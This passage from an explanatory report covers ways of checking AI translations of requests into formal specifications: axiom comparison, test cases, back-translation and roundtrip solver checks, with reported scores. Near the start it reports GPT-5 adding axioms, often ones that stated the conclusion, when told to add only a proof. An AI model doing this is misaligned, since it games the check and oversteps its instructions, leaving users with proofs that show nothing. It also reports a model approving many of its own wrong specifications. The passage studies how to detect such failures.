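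In a second experiment, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to add only the proof. GPT-5 added an axiom at this stage in 107 of 909 runs. More than half of the added axioms stated the conclusion, so those proofs were valid but showed nothing. Ordinary software can catch added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the proof is written.

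The comparison doesn't help when the mistake is already in the translation, as it usually was with DeepSeek-R1. In one single-step answer, the model translated a conclusion about a design by Max as one about a design that Max adores. Its written reasoning mentioned this reading, yet a second model checking the work missed the change. Lean can't detect the change either, because it has only the formal version.

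### Checking a translation without a reference

Asking the model to review its own work isn't enough. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its 191 compilable but wrong specifications, it approved 49 of them. Running the specifications on test cases had exposed all 191, so an office with good examples of right and wrong answers should first test its specifications against them. For monthly_payment, a single case with too large a payment would show that the specification Bₙ ≤ 0 accepts wrong answers.

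When examples are scarce, another option is to translate the formal statement back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that is not given the original request, then uses a second model to compare the translation with the request. Their example is a request to sort a list. A specification that requires only increasing order becomes "the output is in increasing order", and the comparison can reveal that nothing requires the output to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification.

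The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected.

| Method | Score across the four languages |
|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the formal statement | 79.6% to 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.0% to 88.9% |
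| Back-translation and comparison, with the same list | 87.9% to 93.1% |

When the translating model could see the user's request, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong statements, presumably because the translation drifted towards what the user had asked for. Back-translation may help less with better judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4% to 94.8% in a single call, and back-translation made little difference once it had the list. Many of the errors were also easy to spot, since the researchers had created them by negating the whole statement.

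A solver can replace the second model if the English version is translated back into a formula. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a rule into a formula φ, translates φ back into English, and turns that English into a second formula ψ. Z3 then checks whether φ and ψ are equivalent by searching for a situation in which they differ.

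On the first attempt, 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas differed, a model identified the faulty step and redid it, which raised the best result to 94.7%. A wrong formula can still pass. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version will lack it too, and the two formulas will agree.

In a small manual review, one author read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were also faithful. This suggests treating a failed check as a reason for someone to read the formula, because rejecting failures automatically would throw away many good translations.
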